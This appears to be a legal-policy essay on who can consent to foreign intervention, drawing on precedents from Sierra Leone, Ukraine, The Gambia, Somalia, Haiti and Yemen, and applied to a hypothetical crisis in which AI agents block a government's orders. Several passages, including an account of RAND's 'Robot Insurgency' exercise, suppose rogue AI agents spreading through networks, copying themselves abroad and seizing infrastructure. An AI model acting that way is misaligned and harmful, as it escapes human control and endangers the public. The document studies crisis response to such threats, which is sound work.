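Recognition is the acceptance by other states or the United Nations that a given authority is the government. The main argument for using it to determine who can invite intervention is that states already decide whose ambassadors to receive and whose signature on a treaty to trust. An invitation is a similar communication, and it would be odd for a state to accept one from a person whose ambassador it would turn away.

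A government can also keep its recognition after losing control. In *Principle and Practice of Armed Intervention and Consent*, Peters reports an argument made about Yemen that recognition can compensate for a substantial loss of territory. Germany went further when it sent soldiers to evacuate its citizens after the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. It based the soldiers' presence on the "continuous consent" of the Afghan government that had just fallen, whether or not the Taliban would agree.

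The German soldiers left within days and did little harm to anyone's sovereignty, but the legal basis for their presence shows why many lawyers distrust recognition. If a helper's recognition were enough, it could authorise its own intervention by recognising whichever authority consents. Fox warns that an intervening state "will almost certainly recognise the faction issuing the invitation". In December 1979 the Soviet Union treated Babrak Karmal as Afghanistan's leader and relied on his government's request for help, although Soviet troops had put him in power.

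The obvious remedy is to disregard the intervening state's opinion about who the government is and rely on everyone else's, above all the UN's. This works better than Cold War experience would suggest. Fox examined 44 invited interventions in conflicts between 1990 and 2016 and found that the Security Council had commented on 36 of them. It approved 18, condemned 10, and did neither in the other 8. But the Council may not comment until months after troops arrive, and it deadlocked over Crimea and Syria.

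States' reasons for granting or refusing recognition also matter. Taft accepted that non-recognition is usually evidence that a government lacks control. He gave it less weight in Tinoco's case because the states concerned had refused recognition over how Tinoco came to power, without examining whether he governed.

### Democratic legitimacy

Supporters of a democratic test argue that if a state's authority comes from its people, an election is the best evidence of whom they chose, and that outsiders can now check most elections. Fox cites a finding that international observers monitored 80 per cent of national elections as of 2011. Under this test, an elected president driven out by soldiers would keep the right to speak for the country and could call for foreign help to return.

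Traditional international law rejected this. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989, it replaced a dictator with the winner of an election the regime had annulled, but the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20. Wippman treats the episode as proof that nobody may intervene against the will of an effective government. States have also challenged coups selectively, doing little about those in Egypt in 2013 and Thailand in 2014.

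The deeper difficulty is that the helper has to judge another country's politics. It may have to decide whether a president who won a fair election, but has since dismissed judges and closed newspapers, still counts as democratic. Fox replies that the helper need not decide if an international organisation has already observed the vote and determined the winner. He asks why a faction that is allowed to appoint ambassadors and make treaties cannot also consent to foreign troops.

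That is a good answer where an organisation has taken a position, but it does not resolve the difficulty where none has. Even where one has, the helper is relying on what other states have collectively accepted, which is very close to recognition.

### Presidents with a title and little power

Ahmad Tejan Kabbah won Sierra Leone's presidential election in 1996, during a civil war. Soldiers overthrew him in May 1997, and he fled to neighbouring Guinea, where he appealed to the chair of ECOWAS for help. He no longer controlled the capital or the ministries, though Nigerian troops held the main airport and militias loyal to him fought on in parts of the countryside. African leaders called on ECOWAS to help restore constitutional order, and no state recognised the junta.

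In October the Security Council demanded that the junta give up power. It imposed an oil and arms embargo and authorised ECOWAS to enforce it, but did not authorise an attack. Nigerian-led troops drove the junta out in February 1998 anyway. The Council then welcomed the end of the junta's rule and commended "the important role" of ECOWAS. Fox notes that some lawyers question whether this amounted to approval after the fact.

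Viktor Yanukovych had much less success. He left Kyiv in February 2014 after months of protests, and parliament removed him and installed an interim government. *The Yanukovych Letter* (Grant, 2015) reproduces a statement that Russia sent the UN on 3 March. In it Yanukovych called himself "the legally elected President of Ukraine" and appealed to President Putin to use Russia's armed forces to restore order. Peters adds that Yanukovych later confirmed that he had asked for Russian support on 1 March. By that date he was in Russia and controlled no part of the Ukrainian state.

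Viktor Yanukovych's legal claim to the presidency was stronger than his hold on power. International observers had praised the election he won in 2010, and parliament's vote to remove him fell short of the three-quarters majority the constitution required for impeachment. Few governments were persuaded by his claim. Britain told the Security Council that he had abandoned his office, his capital and his country. On 15 March 2014, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for a draft resolution against the coming referendum in Crimea, and Russia vetoed it. Later that month the General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11.

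Soldiers without insignia had been seizing buildings in Crimea since 27 February, so the letter also came too late to cover those acts. Russia had to prove that the invitation was valid, which Grant calls a heavy burden, but the letter came from a fugitive through the Russian government, which wanted to use it.

Adama Barrow asked for outside help in The Gambia before he had ever governed the country. He had defeated Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled for 22 years, in the election of December 2016. Jammeh conceded, then changed his mind and refused to leave office. In January 2017 Barrow was sworn in at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked the United Nations, the African Union and ECOWAS for help, although he controlled at most the embassy.

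On 19 January the Security Council endorsed the decisions of ECOWAS and the African Union to recognise Barrow, and urged all Gambians to respect the result. It did not authorise force, as several members, including Bolivia and Egypt, pointed out. ECOWAS troops gathered on the border, and Jammeh left the country on 21 January. Fox writes that no foreign troops entered, but Senegal's army had announced on 19 January that its soldiers had crossed the border, and an ECOWAS force stayed on afterwards to protect Barrow.

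Under a strict control test, the junta was the government of Sierra Leone for most of a year, and Jammeh was the government of The Gambia until he left the country. Almost no state wanted either result. The presumption of continuity could support Kabbah's claim, because he had governed until the coup, but not Barrow's, because he had not governed before.

Kabbah and Barrow had both won elections and had nearly universal recognition, so their cases don't show whether democracy or recognition mattered more. Ukraine is better evidence because Yanukovych had won a fair election and had a plausible complaint about his removal, but had little recognition outside Russia. Almost nobody accepted his invitation as valid, which suggests that recognition by states other than the intervening one mattered most. The evidence is thin, however, since most governments would probably have rejected any document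 that Russia used to justify taking Crimea.

### Control when machines carry out the orders

All of these rivals were people. In the Arvenian case the president has no human rival on the first morning, but the machines that carry out her orders no longer do so reliably. Suppose the situation worsens, and by Thursday AI agents determine who gets paid, which districts have electricity and which messages arrive, although her officials hold every public building and the army is loyal. No court appears to have applied the control test to a government in that position, so the argument has to start from the purpose of the test.

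The AI is not a rival government. It claims no authority over Arvenia and sends no ambassadors, and no state recognises it. Wippman quotes a description of state practice that refers to a "group of nationals" in effective control of their state, and a set of payment agents is plainly not a group of nationals. Taft also quotes the jurist Edwin Borchard, who described a general de facto government as one that has completely replaced the regular authorities, so that its loans and contracts bind the nation. Arvenia's agents may have taken over some of the government's work, but no creditor regards them as the Arvenian state. If they began to issue decrees, other states would still have to decide to treat them as Arvenia's.

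That rules out the AI as a claimant, but it does not settle whether the president still has a valid claim. A government can lose control without anyone else gaining it. In Wippman's most extreme category of cases, all semblance of internal order disappears, and this could happen without a rival. Moore's formula includes the ability to carry out duties at home and obligations abroad. A cabinet that cannot pay a nurse, redirect a police unit or reach its own embassies does badly on both. Tolmark's ambassador could reasonably doubt the value of the president's signature if the president cannot ensure that the engineers will have power and a working door.

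Moore was describing when a newcomer has become a government, and an established government does not have to keep passing the same test. More importantly, lost control in a civil war is evidence that many people have changed sides, but a frozen payment system is not. Arvenians who never received the president's order have not disobeyed it. A fairer measure of her control is whether people obey her orders when they arrive by radio or on paper, and on Thursday they still do.

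In January 1964, soldiers in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, mutinied over their pay and their British officers, and President Julius Nyerere lost control of the capital. The mutineers made demands but did not set up a government. At Nyerere's request, British troops landed and ended the mutiny, and Wippman found that the action drew little comment at the UN. Nyerere could no longer enforce his orders, but he was still the person who could consent to intervention. Haiti's government was in a similar position after the 2010 earthquake destroyed most of its ministries, and foreign states continued to seek its agreement to their relief operations.

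The comparison with Tanganyika gets weaker the longer the crisis lasts. The mutiny was over within about a week, while Arvenia's crisis might go on for months. If the agents pay police officers who follow the automated dispatches and stop paying those who follow the president, more and more officers will follow the dispatches. The president would then have lost the officers' obedience as well as the means of sending them orders, and she would fail the control test even on the generous reading.

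She should still count as the government. Nobody would have replaced her, so if she did not count, Arvenia would have no one who could invite or refuse outside help. Refusing help matters at least as much as inviting it when a frightened neighbour has troops ready. Her claim would have to rest on recognition and her election, as Kabbah's did.

### Two claimants in Arvenia

Suppose that on Thursday night a retired general who lost the last election seizes the capital with two battalions whose field radios do not depend on the data centre. He announces a committee of national recovery, declares the president deposed and invites Tolmark's two hundred soldiers to disconnect the data centre. The president has withdrawn to a provincial town with her cabinet and repeats that Tolmark's soldiers must stay out.

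The table shows the result each test would give, starting with the situation before the general acted. It leaves out Tolmark's own recognition, for the reason Fox gives.

| Situation | Effective control | Recognition by other states | Democratic legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president is in her office, but the agents block most of her orders | The president, while people obey the orders that reach them | The president | The president |
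| The general has held the capital for two days | Probably still the president, because he cannot show permanence | The president, unless other states quickly switch | The president |
| The general has run the whole country for two years | The general | Whichever of them most states accept | The president, at least until her term would have ended |

During the crisis, then, the tests largely give the same answer, and Tolmark has to keep its soldiers at home. After two years the answers may differ, but by then the immediate danger from the data centre should be over, whatever the outcome. The main risk is in the first days, when Tolmark will want the general to be the government because he is offering what it asked for. His case would also sound plausible, because he holds the building and has working radios, while the president cannot telephone her ministries.

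Tolmark could ask a regional organisation or the Security Council to state publicly whom it regards as Arvenia's government, as the Council did for The Gambia. If that body names the president, the general's invitation is a request from an opposition group, and paragraph 246 applies to it however sensible his plan is.

Some of what the general offers may still be useful, because his soldiers block the way to the machines and Tolmark's engineers cannot work without their cooperation. The president can address this in her own consent by allowing Tolmark to negotiate safe passage with the officers at the door, while stating that this does not mean she or Tolmark accepts the general as the government.

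## When no authority is able to answer

The president and the general disagreed about who governed Arvenia, but Tolmark could get an answer from either of them. In another version of the crisis, Tolmark asks for permission to send its engineers and gets no reply. Tolmark cannot tell from the silence alone whether the government has made a decision but cannot send it, can be reached but cannot decide before the damage is done, or no longer exists.

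International law sometimes treats silence as agreement. In 1908 Siam, now Thailand, received French maps that put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side of the border, and did not object for many years. The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that Siam had accepted the line. The Court relied on the maxim that a silent party appears to consent if it ought to have spoken and was able to.

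That reasoning does not help Tolmark. A cabinet whose communications have failed cannot object, and it may have voted to refuse help an hour before they failed. A cabinet that is still arguing can object, but Siam had years to do so, and a few hours of silence usually mean that people are undecided. If no government exists, there is nobody whose silence could count as consent. The state survives the loss of its government, and its neighbours still owe it the same duties. A neighbour also gains nothing by announcing that it will enter at noon unless someone objects, because it would still be presuming consent.

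### The duty to reply

The nearest rule on incapacity comes from disaster relief. In 2016 the International Law Commission adopted draft articles on the protection of persons in disasters, which are separate from its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Draft Article 13, external assistance "requires the consent of the affected State", which the state may not withhold arbitrarily. When the state receives a proper offer of help, it must also make its decision known in good time, "whenever possible".

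Under the Commission's commentary, "whenever possible" covers only extreme situations in which a state cannot form a view on consent "due to the lack of a functioning Government or circumstances of equal incapacity". Because the Commission attached the phrase only to the duty to reply, a state in that position does no wrong by staying silent, but foreign relief workers still need permission to enter. The commentary does not identify anyone who could give it.

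The exception clearly covers a government that has ceased to exist. It applies less clearly to a cabinet that has decided how to answer but cannot communicate its decision, though it would be unreasonable to blame ministers for a communications failure. Such a cabinet should still try to respond. The Commission accepts many forms of response, including a single public notice that answers every offer, so one working radio transmitter would be enough.

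The Commission is much less sympathetic to a government that is merely slow. It considers that failure to answer an offer within a reasonable time may itself count as arbitrarily withholding consent. It does not define a reasonable time in days. That might be a day or two after an earthquake, or an afternoon when Arvenia's payments are failing. The Commission also sees a strong inference that a refusal is arbitrary if the state rejects a proper offer when no other help is available.

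The draft articles give nobody a right to enter without consent, even if the state's refusal is arbitrary. The commentary's example from Syria is consistent with this. In February 2014 the Security Council condemned the denial of humanitarian access there. In July it authorised UN agencies and their partners to use certain border crossings after notifying the Syrian authorities. The Council replaced Syria's consent with its own decision, rather than leaving individual states to judge that Syria had forfeited its right to refuse.

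A government that foresees its own incapacity has a duty to seek help beforehand. Draft Article 11 requires a state to seek help to the extent that a disaster manifestly exceeds its capacity, and the commentary includes disasters that appear likely to do so. The Commission chose "seek" over "request" because, in its view, a request implies that the state's consent is complete once a helper accepts, whereas seeking help opens a negotiation. This distinction could matter a great deal early in an AI crisis. If Arvenia asks Tolmark for twelve engineers and communications then fail, Tolmark can accept and send them without hearing from Arvenia again. If Arvenia had only broadcast a general appeal, Tolmark would not know what Arvenia would agree to.

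The draft articles would cover an AI crisis only if its effects made it a disaster, which they define as a calamitous event that seriously disrupts society through, for example, widespread loss of life or large-scale material damage. A week without electricity would probably qualify, but a morning of missing ministry messages would not. The commentary mentions engineers and technical specialists among relief personnel, which fits Tolmark's first offer, but breaking into a machine to suspend an agent is much harder to describe as relief.

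The draft articles are not a binding treaty, but governments are now negotiating one. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly decided in December 2024 to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2027. Governments proposed amendments during 2025, and a working group met in April 2026 to combine them with the Commission's text. It then set a second deadline for proposals (Platform on Disaster Displacement, 2026). A preparatory committee met from 31 August to 4 September, and the General Assembly's legal committee took up the subject in October. A three-week conference is due to open in Manila on 25 January 2027, with two more weeks in August if delegates need them (United Nations, *Sixth Committee (Legal)*). The wording of Article 13 therefore remains open, and delegates could use the conference to settle who answers for a state that has no functioning government.

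### Ministries without computers

Cyberattacks disabled major government systems in Costa Rica and Vanuatu in 2022, but both governments could still accept help. In April, the Conti ransomware gang attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies. The tax and customs systems were down for weeks, and officials went back to paper forms. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. Costa Rica received help from the United States, Spain and Microsoft, among others. In Vanuatu, an attack in November took almost the whole government network offline within days of a new prime minister taking office. Officials used private email, their own phones, and pen and paper for about a month while Australia helped restore the network.

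In both countries the attackers disabled computers, but the ministers could still speak. The failure of a government's network is therefore weak evidence that the state cannot answer. A helper that relies on this evidence ought to be able to show that it also tried to reach the government by private telephone, through the country's embassies and at the minister's home.

Costa Rica also took about three weeks after the first attack to issue its emergency decree, even though its new president could still communicate. The presidency changed hands during that time. A country facing AI agents that were copying themselves abroad might not have three weeks, and a scheduled change of government could fall during its crisis too.

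### Somalia had no government to ask

When Mohamed Siad Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991, no successor took control of Somalia. Armed factions divided the country, and famine followed. On 3 December 1992, in Resolution 794, the Security Council unanimously found that the human tragedy there was a threat to international peace and security, and authorised states to use "all necessary means" to make relief operations secure. An American-led force began landing six days later.

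The resolution mentions urgent calls from Somalia for help, but the Council did not treat them as a government's consent. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to authorise force without consent. It also described the situation as unique and the response as exceptional, because several members were wary of setting a precedent. Before the troops came ashore, an American envoy spoke to the two main faction leaders in Mogadishu and asked them to keep their fighters away. This probably saved lives, but neither leader could consent on Somalia's behalf.

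Somalia is the clearest precedent for a state with no government, and it supports the strict view. If member states had believed that the absence of a government removed the need for consent, they could have sent troops without a Chapter VII resolution, but they waited for one even though people were starving. By the time the Security Council authorized force, almost two years had passed since Barre fled, a delay that would be dangerous in a crisis that unfolds within hours. The Council can authorize force much faster than that, but only if no permanent member vetoes the resolution.

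### Haiti had leaders with a doubtful mandate

Throughout Haiti's crisis, there has been someone other states could ask for consent to intervene, though that person's right to give it was often disputed. Gunmen killed President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021. Ariel Henry, whom Moïse had named prime minister two days earlier, took over without an election or a working parliament. In October 2022, Henry's cabinet asked for a foreign armed force to fight the gangs that controlled much of the capital. Opponents said an unelected prime minister had no right to invite one.

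The Security Council imposed sanctions on gang leaders that month. A year later, in Resolution 2699, it authorised a security mission led by Kenya. The Council acted under Chapter VII, so nobody had to decide whether Henry's request would have been enough by itself. Combining a request with a Council mandate is probably the best way to handle a doubtful invitation. The request shows that the people in office want help, and the mandate makes the operation lawful even if they had no authority to ask for it.

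Even with the mandate, the mission still needed a Haitian government. In March 2024 Henry signed an agreement on the mission while in Nairobi, and gangs attacked Haiti's airport before he returned. He could not get home and announced that he would resign. Kenya then put the deployment on hold until Haiti had an administration it could work with, even though the Council's authorisation still stood. The first Kenyan police arrived in June, after a transitional council had taken office. Foreign police need someone to assign them districts, share intelligence and receive the people they arrest, and a Council resolution does not provide any of that. Engineers in an AI crisis would have just as great a need for someone to give them passwords and system diagrams.

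In September 2025 the Council replaced this mission with a larger Gang Suppression Force. On 18 October 2026 gangs ambushed an armoured vehicle near Port-au-Prince, and four Salvadoran aviation technicians from the force disappeared. Within ten days El Salvador had about 1,300 soldiers in Haiti. ABC Color's *El Salvador despliega unos 1.300 soldados en Haití* (2026) puts the whole UN-backed force at just over 1,000 and describes the new deployment as outside the force's mandate. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, whom the transitional council had appointed, said nothing in public. An unnamed official told Le Nouvelliste that El Salvador was acting in communication with the government, which preferred to keep quiet and act.

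On 28 October El Salvador's foreign ministry announced that President Nayib Bukele had telephoned Fils-Aimé about the rescue operation. The ministry said the operation was already under way and would continue with more than 2,000 soldiers, according to Independent en Español's *El Salvador confirma el despliegue de más de 2.000 soldados en Haití* (2026). The prime minister's office confirmed the call. But according to UA.News' *El Salvador plans to send over 2,000 troops to Haiti*, the office described cooperation within the UN-backed force and did not make clear whether the new troops would belong to that force.

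By late November the UN was saying that only 200 of the 2,500 Salvadorans served under the force. The rest relied on a bilateral agreement whose terms are secret, though C5N's *La polémica intervención de Bukele en Haití* (2026) mentions reports that it includes building three prisons. Lindstrom and Cooper's *Bukele's Troops in Haiti* (2026) places the deployment "beyond legal constraints and U.N. guardrails".

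Haiti's prime minister was able to talk by phone in October, so incapacity does not explain the government's silence. If he agreed privately before the first aircraft landed, El Salvador had consent from the start. If he agreed only during the call that El Salvador announced on 28 October, hundreds of soldiers had already been in the country for days without consent, and the call could not make their earlier presence lawful. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. El Salvador could show when he agreed by publishing a dated request, as Nigeria did in Benin.

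Some form of consent probably exists by now. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bukele remplace 96 militaires salvadoriens et dévoile le nombre impressionnant de volontaires* (2026) reports that the Haitian authorities are considering a request to extend the mission, which implies that they accept it and that it has an end date. Haitians also demonstrated in support of the Salvadoran troops on 18 November, but demonstrators cannot bind a state or check whether soldiers are keeping to an agreement that nobody outside the two governments has read.

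### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

No government has yet had to answer such a request while AI agents were disrupting its communications. The closest substitute for a real case is a set of exercises that RAND ran over two months from the spring of 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". The players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

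At the start, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were hitting other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

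The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not prepare for war with China while cooperating closely with it. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them favour more aggressive and preventive action.

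In a real crisis, requests for permission would go out during that first week, before anyone knew the cause. A government that suspects its neighbour of the attack is very unlikely to invite the neighbour's engineers into its data centres. The neighbour may see an attack coming from a country that does not answer messages and conclude that the silence is hostile. Tolmark could make this mistake about the disturbances on its power line. With better attribution, Arvenia would know whom it could trust, and Tolmark would know that it was not under attack.

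The players also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. American law mostly governs this within the United States, but isolating a data centre in another country requires someone there to agree. In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the agents, and suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues record no discussion of whose consent the United States would need to do this abroad, although the agents in the scenario were all over the world.

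All four groups recommended measures that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign partners. Only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so ordinary channels would be unreliable. The other three, which included senior officials, had two hours to deal with an alarming scenario and may have run out of time to raise the problem. The participants were also Americans discussing an imaginary attack, so their conversations cannot show what a foreign cabinet would do. The omission is still worrying, because a helper that also assumes its messages will get through may mistake a broken line for a government that no longer functions.

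### Acting first and asking later

Someone in Tolmark's government will eventually argue for acting now and getting approval from Arvenia's government afterwards. Anyone who argues this is assuming that waiting will cause serious and irreversible harm, and that Arvenia's government would agree if it could respond. They are also assuming that it will approve once communications return, and that its approval will fully make up for acting without consent.

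The case for intervening without consent is strongest when an adversarial system is copying itself. A delay of two days could let it spread from one building to ten countries. A neighbour that waited for consent would have obeyed the law but left everyone worse off, including Arvenia. States have also been fairly lenient towards interveners with good motives. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice declared Britain's minesweeping unlawful, but it considered that declaration sufficient satisfaction and awarded Albania no damages for the minesweeping. The Security Council commended ECOWAS after ECOWAS troops drove out Sierra Leone's junta.

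Leniency does not amount to permission, though, because later approval is only a waiver. The Commission's 2001 articles require that waiver to be itself valid, and it does not stop other states from objecting to a use of force. Assuming that Arvenia would have agreed is presumed consent again, with the same defects. Tolmark might cite fear for its own grid to plead necessity or to claim that Arvenia is "unwilling or unable", but neither argument would depend on anyone's approval.

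The worst problem is who gives the approval. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. In February 1979 the government that Vietnam had installed signed a treaty of friendship giving Vietnamese troops a legal basis to stay. Many Cambodians were surely glad to see the Khmer Rouge go. But the new government could not have survived without Vietnam's army, so its signature was no evidence of what a free Cambodian government would have decided. The UN General Assembly called for foreign forces to withdraw and kept seating the Khmer Rouge's delegation, an ugly result that shows how little weight states gave to an approval the intervener had made possible.

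If later approval made an unlawful entry lawful, an intervener would have a strong incentive to install or keep in office a government that would approve. This objection is weaker when the approving government held office before the intervener arrived and would remain in office if it left. Arvenia's president meets both conditions, but a general whom Tolmark's soldiers had helped into the capital would not.

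In an AI crisis, however, even a legitimate and independent government may come to depend on its helper's technical skills. Suppose Tolmark's engineers have entered without permission, suspended the agents and taken control of the grid. The president resumes her duties, and Tolmark asks her to approve what it did. If she refuses, the only people who know how to keep the power on might leave. Nobody has threatened her, and she may be grateful, but she is not in a good position to say no. Her approval would count for more if she gave it after Arvenian staff had taken back control of the grid and Tolmark's engineers had left.

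### Forty-eight hours without an answer

Suppose the president never had her meeting with Tolmark's ambassador. On Tuesday morning she is in a town four hours' drive from the capital, most of her ministers are elsewhere in the country, and the agents stop delivering ministry messages. The public telephone network also fails. Tolmark sends its three offers at noon. No minister can reply through the usual channels until noon on Thursday.

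Arvenia can answer for much of that time. Tolmark has an embassy in the capital, and its diplomats are already in the country lawfully. One of them could drive to the president with the offers on paper and bring back a signed reply before midnight. Tolmark could also broadcast its offer on a frequency that Arvenians near the border can receive, and ask the president to reply by radio. The real gap may therefore be closer to ten hours than forty-eight if Tolmark looks for the president instead of waiting for an email.

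During those ten hours Tolmark can do a good deal without anyone's consent. It can disconnect the shared power line at its own end, which removes much of the danger to its grid. It can also assemble the engineers at the border and have the cyber unit study the system from public documents. It should not let the unit into the machines, because nobody yet knows whether the cause is accidental or adversarial, and an agent that looks faulty from outside may be keeping the hospitals supplied. Tolmark assumed at first that waiting is worse than acting, and that could well be wrong.

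An official below cabinet rank might still be able to help. The law of treaties offers a rough guide to who can speak for a state, although an invitation need not be a treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, a head of government and a foreign minister can each bind their country without showing special authority. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country, but normally needs express authority to bind his own state to it. In a 2006 case between the Congo and Rwanda, the International Court of Justice observed that other officials may also be authorised to bind a state in matters within their field. The head of Arvenia's grid company could therefore probably agree with her counterpart in Tolmark to disconnect the shared line, but she could not agree to let a foreign cyber unit into the system that pays pensions.

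Diplomats have spoken for a state after its government collapsed. In January 1992, a year after Barre fled, the chargé d'affaires at Somalia's UN mission wrote to the Security Council, which treated her letter as a request by Somalia to consider the situation. The letter was enough to put Somalia on the Council's agenda, but when the Council authorised troops in December, it relied on its own powers.

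Arvenia's ambassador in Tolmark is in a stronger position than that, because his government still exists, but he has no instructions. Unless Arvenia has named him in advance as a fallback authority, he cannot admit the cyber unit or the soldiers, and Tolmark's government knows this. His ordinary duties still allow him to have his consular staff issue visas to the twelve engineers, so that they can cross the border as soon as the president agrees. His staff can also issue visas to technicians from the software supplier, whom the director of the data centre can probably admit herself. If the supplier has people in Tolmark, this may be the fastest lawful way to get expert help into the building.

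Tolmark might press him to go further and sign a paper that lets the state engineers start work on Tuesday evening. Under the Vienna Convention, an act by someone without authority to represent the state has no legal effect "unless afterwards confirmed by that State". If the same rule applies to an invitation, and the president confirms the paper on Thursday, the consent may count from the moment the paper was signed. That would put Tolmark in a better position than if it had entered with no invitation and obtained a waiver later. The point is untested, so it is too weak a basis for an armed operation.

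The ambassador would be wise to limit such a paper to the engineers, make it expire at the first contact with any minister, and state in it that he has no instructions. That statement would protect him at home and make the risk clear to Tolmark. If the president rejects the paper when it reaches her, the engineers will have been working in Arvenia without permission since Tuesday evening, and Tolmark will be unable to claim it was misled.

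## When the authorities disagree

Once Arvenia's president and prime minister can speak to the outside world again, they may give Tolmark opposite instructions. In this version of the scenario, both belong to the one recognised government, and nobody disputes that it governs Arvenia.

### Who speaks for a state

Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister bind their country, but it does not rank the three officials. It therefore does not settle the matter when a president agrees to something and a prime minister objects.

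A state sometimes claims after making an agreement that its representative had no right to consent. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it can invalidate its consent to a treaty on that ground only if the breach of its domestic law was "manifest" and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be "objectively evident" to any state acting in good faith and following normal practice.

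Nigeria argued before the International Court of Justice that it was not bound by a maritime boundary its head of state had agreed with Cameroon's president in 1975, because its constitution had required the approval of its Supreme Military Council. In 2002 the Court accepted that rules about who may sign treaties are fundamental. But it held that a limit on a head of state's powers is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, and that states have no general duty to follow each other's constitutional developments. The ruling makes it quite hard for a state to disown what its president signed.

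Both articles cover only written agreements between states, so they apply to a president's spoken request for help only by analogy. The analogy is fairly strong for Article 7. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Danish claims to Greenland, and in 1933 the International Court's predecessor held Norway to that spoken answer. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on unilateral declarations name the same three officials.

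Article 46 fits invitations less well than treaties. Many treaties need ratification after signature, which gives a parliament time to object, but an invitation can bring soldiers across a border before most ministers have heard of it. A state asked to help should therefore check the inviter's powers more carefully than a treaty partner has to. The drafters of Article 46 were also thinking of states that take on obligations, whereas a divided government may be arguing over whether foreign troops should leave, as Yemen's was at the end of 2025.

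### Yemen's council on 30 December 2025

Yemen's recognised government has been at war for more than a decade with the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that holds the capital, Sanaa. Emirati troops arrived as part of the Saudi-led coalition that intervened in 2015 at the request of President Abd Rabbuh Mansour Hadi. In April 2022 Hadi handed his powers to an eight-member Presidential Leadership Council chaired by Rashad al-Alimi. *Yemen's Troubled Presidential Leadership Council*, a 2023 analysis by the International Crisis Group, says he did so at the behest of Saudi Arabia and the UAE and that Yemenis had no part in the deliberations. The members of the UN Security Council welcomed the transfer, according to the Saudi Gazette.

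In early December 2025 the Southern Transitional Council, an Emirati-backed separatist movement with three seats on the leadership council, seized the eastern governorates of Hadramawt and Mahra. Long War Journal's *UAE forces to depart Yemen after Saudi demands, strikes* reports that on 26 December the separatists refused to withdraw, and that early on 30 December coalition aircraft bombed a shipment from the Emirates at the port of Mukalla. The coalition's Saudi spokesman said the shipment contained weapons and combat vehicles for the separatists. The Emirates replied that there were no weapons and that the vehicles were for their own troops.

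Hours later al-Alimi issued a decree annulling the joint defence agreement with the Emirates, giving all Emirati forces twenty-four hours to leave Yemen, and ordering a Saudi-backed government force to take over the military camps in the two governorates. He also declared a ninety-day state of emergency.

The separatist leader Aidarous al-Zubaidi and three other council members, Faraj al-Bahsani, Tariq Saleh and Abu Zaraa al-Muharrami, rejected all this the same day. The National's *Yemeni Presidential Council members denounce 'unilateral decisions' by chairman* (2025) quotes their argument that the council is a collective body that decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority. They held that a chairman acting alone could not make a sovereign or military decision, and that his order had no legal effect.

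They also claimed that nobody could end a coalition member's role in Yemen, and TRT World's *Yemen's STC rejects deadline for pullout of UAE forces* reports that this included the council itself. That claim goes too far. Yemen could not expel the Emirates from the Saudi-led coalition, but coalition membership does not entitle a state to keep troops in another country. The International Court held in the Congo's case against Uganda that a government can withdraw its consent to foreign troops at any time. If no Yemeni authority could ask the Emirati troops to leave, they would no longer be there with Yemen's consent.

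In its *UAE Statement on Ongoing Developments in Yemen* (2025), the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that Emirati forces were in Yemen "at the request of the legitimate Yemeni government" and within the coalition. This was an awkward argument for staying, since the chairman of that government's highest body had just ordered them to leave. The Saudi foreign ministry, in a statement that appears in Ajel's *Saudi Arabia Expresses Disappointment over Pressure Exerted by UAE*, called the order "the Republic of Yemen's request", urged the Emirates to accept it and declared full support for al-Alimi, without mentioning the four dissenters. The ministry also cited a threat to Saudi national security, so Saudi Arabia was hardly a neutral judge of who spoke for Yemen.

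The Emirates avoided the legal question by leaving without accepting that al-Alimi had the power to order them out. Their defence ministry announced on 30 December that it would withdraw its remaining counterterrorism personnel "of its own volition", according to Aletihad's *UAE Ministry of Defence issues statement on developments in Yemen*, and on 2 January it said they had all gone.

### What the founding rules allowed

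In his decree, al-Alimi cited two provisions of Hadi's 2022 declaration, the council's founding text. The English version on his website, *Presidential Decree Calling for Withdrawal of UAE Forces from Yemen*, refers to paragraph H. That must be a mistake, because paragraph H deals with vacancies on the council and has no seventh item for him to cite. The Arabic text in the Saudi newspaper Okaz uses the seventh letter in the traditional Arabic order, which corresponds to G.

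The full text in Yemen's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Issuance of a presidential declaration on the transfer of power* lists the chairman's exclusive powers in paragraph G. Al-Alimi relied on his supreme command of the armed forces and his power to declare a state of emergency. The emergency was legally well founded, because only a two-thirds majority of the council can block one, and four of its eight members are too few. His command of the armed forces gave him a reasonable case for telling an allied army to leave. He did not cite his exclusive power to represent the Republic "at home and abroad", though that power matters most to a foreign government deciding whether he speaks for Yemen.

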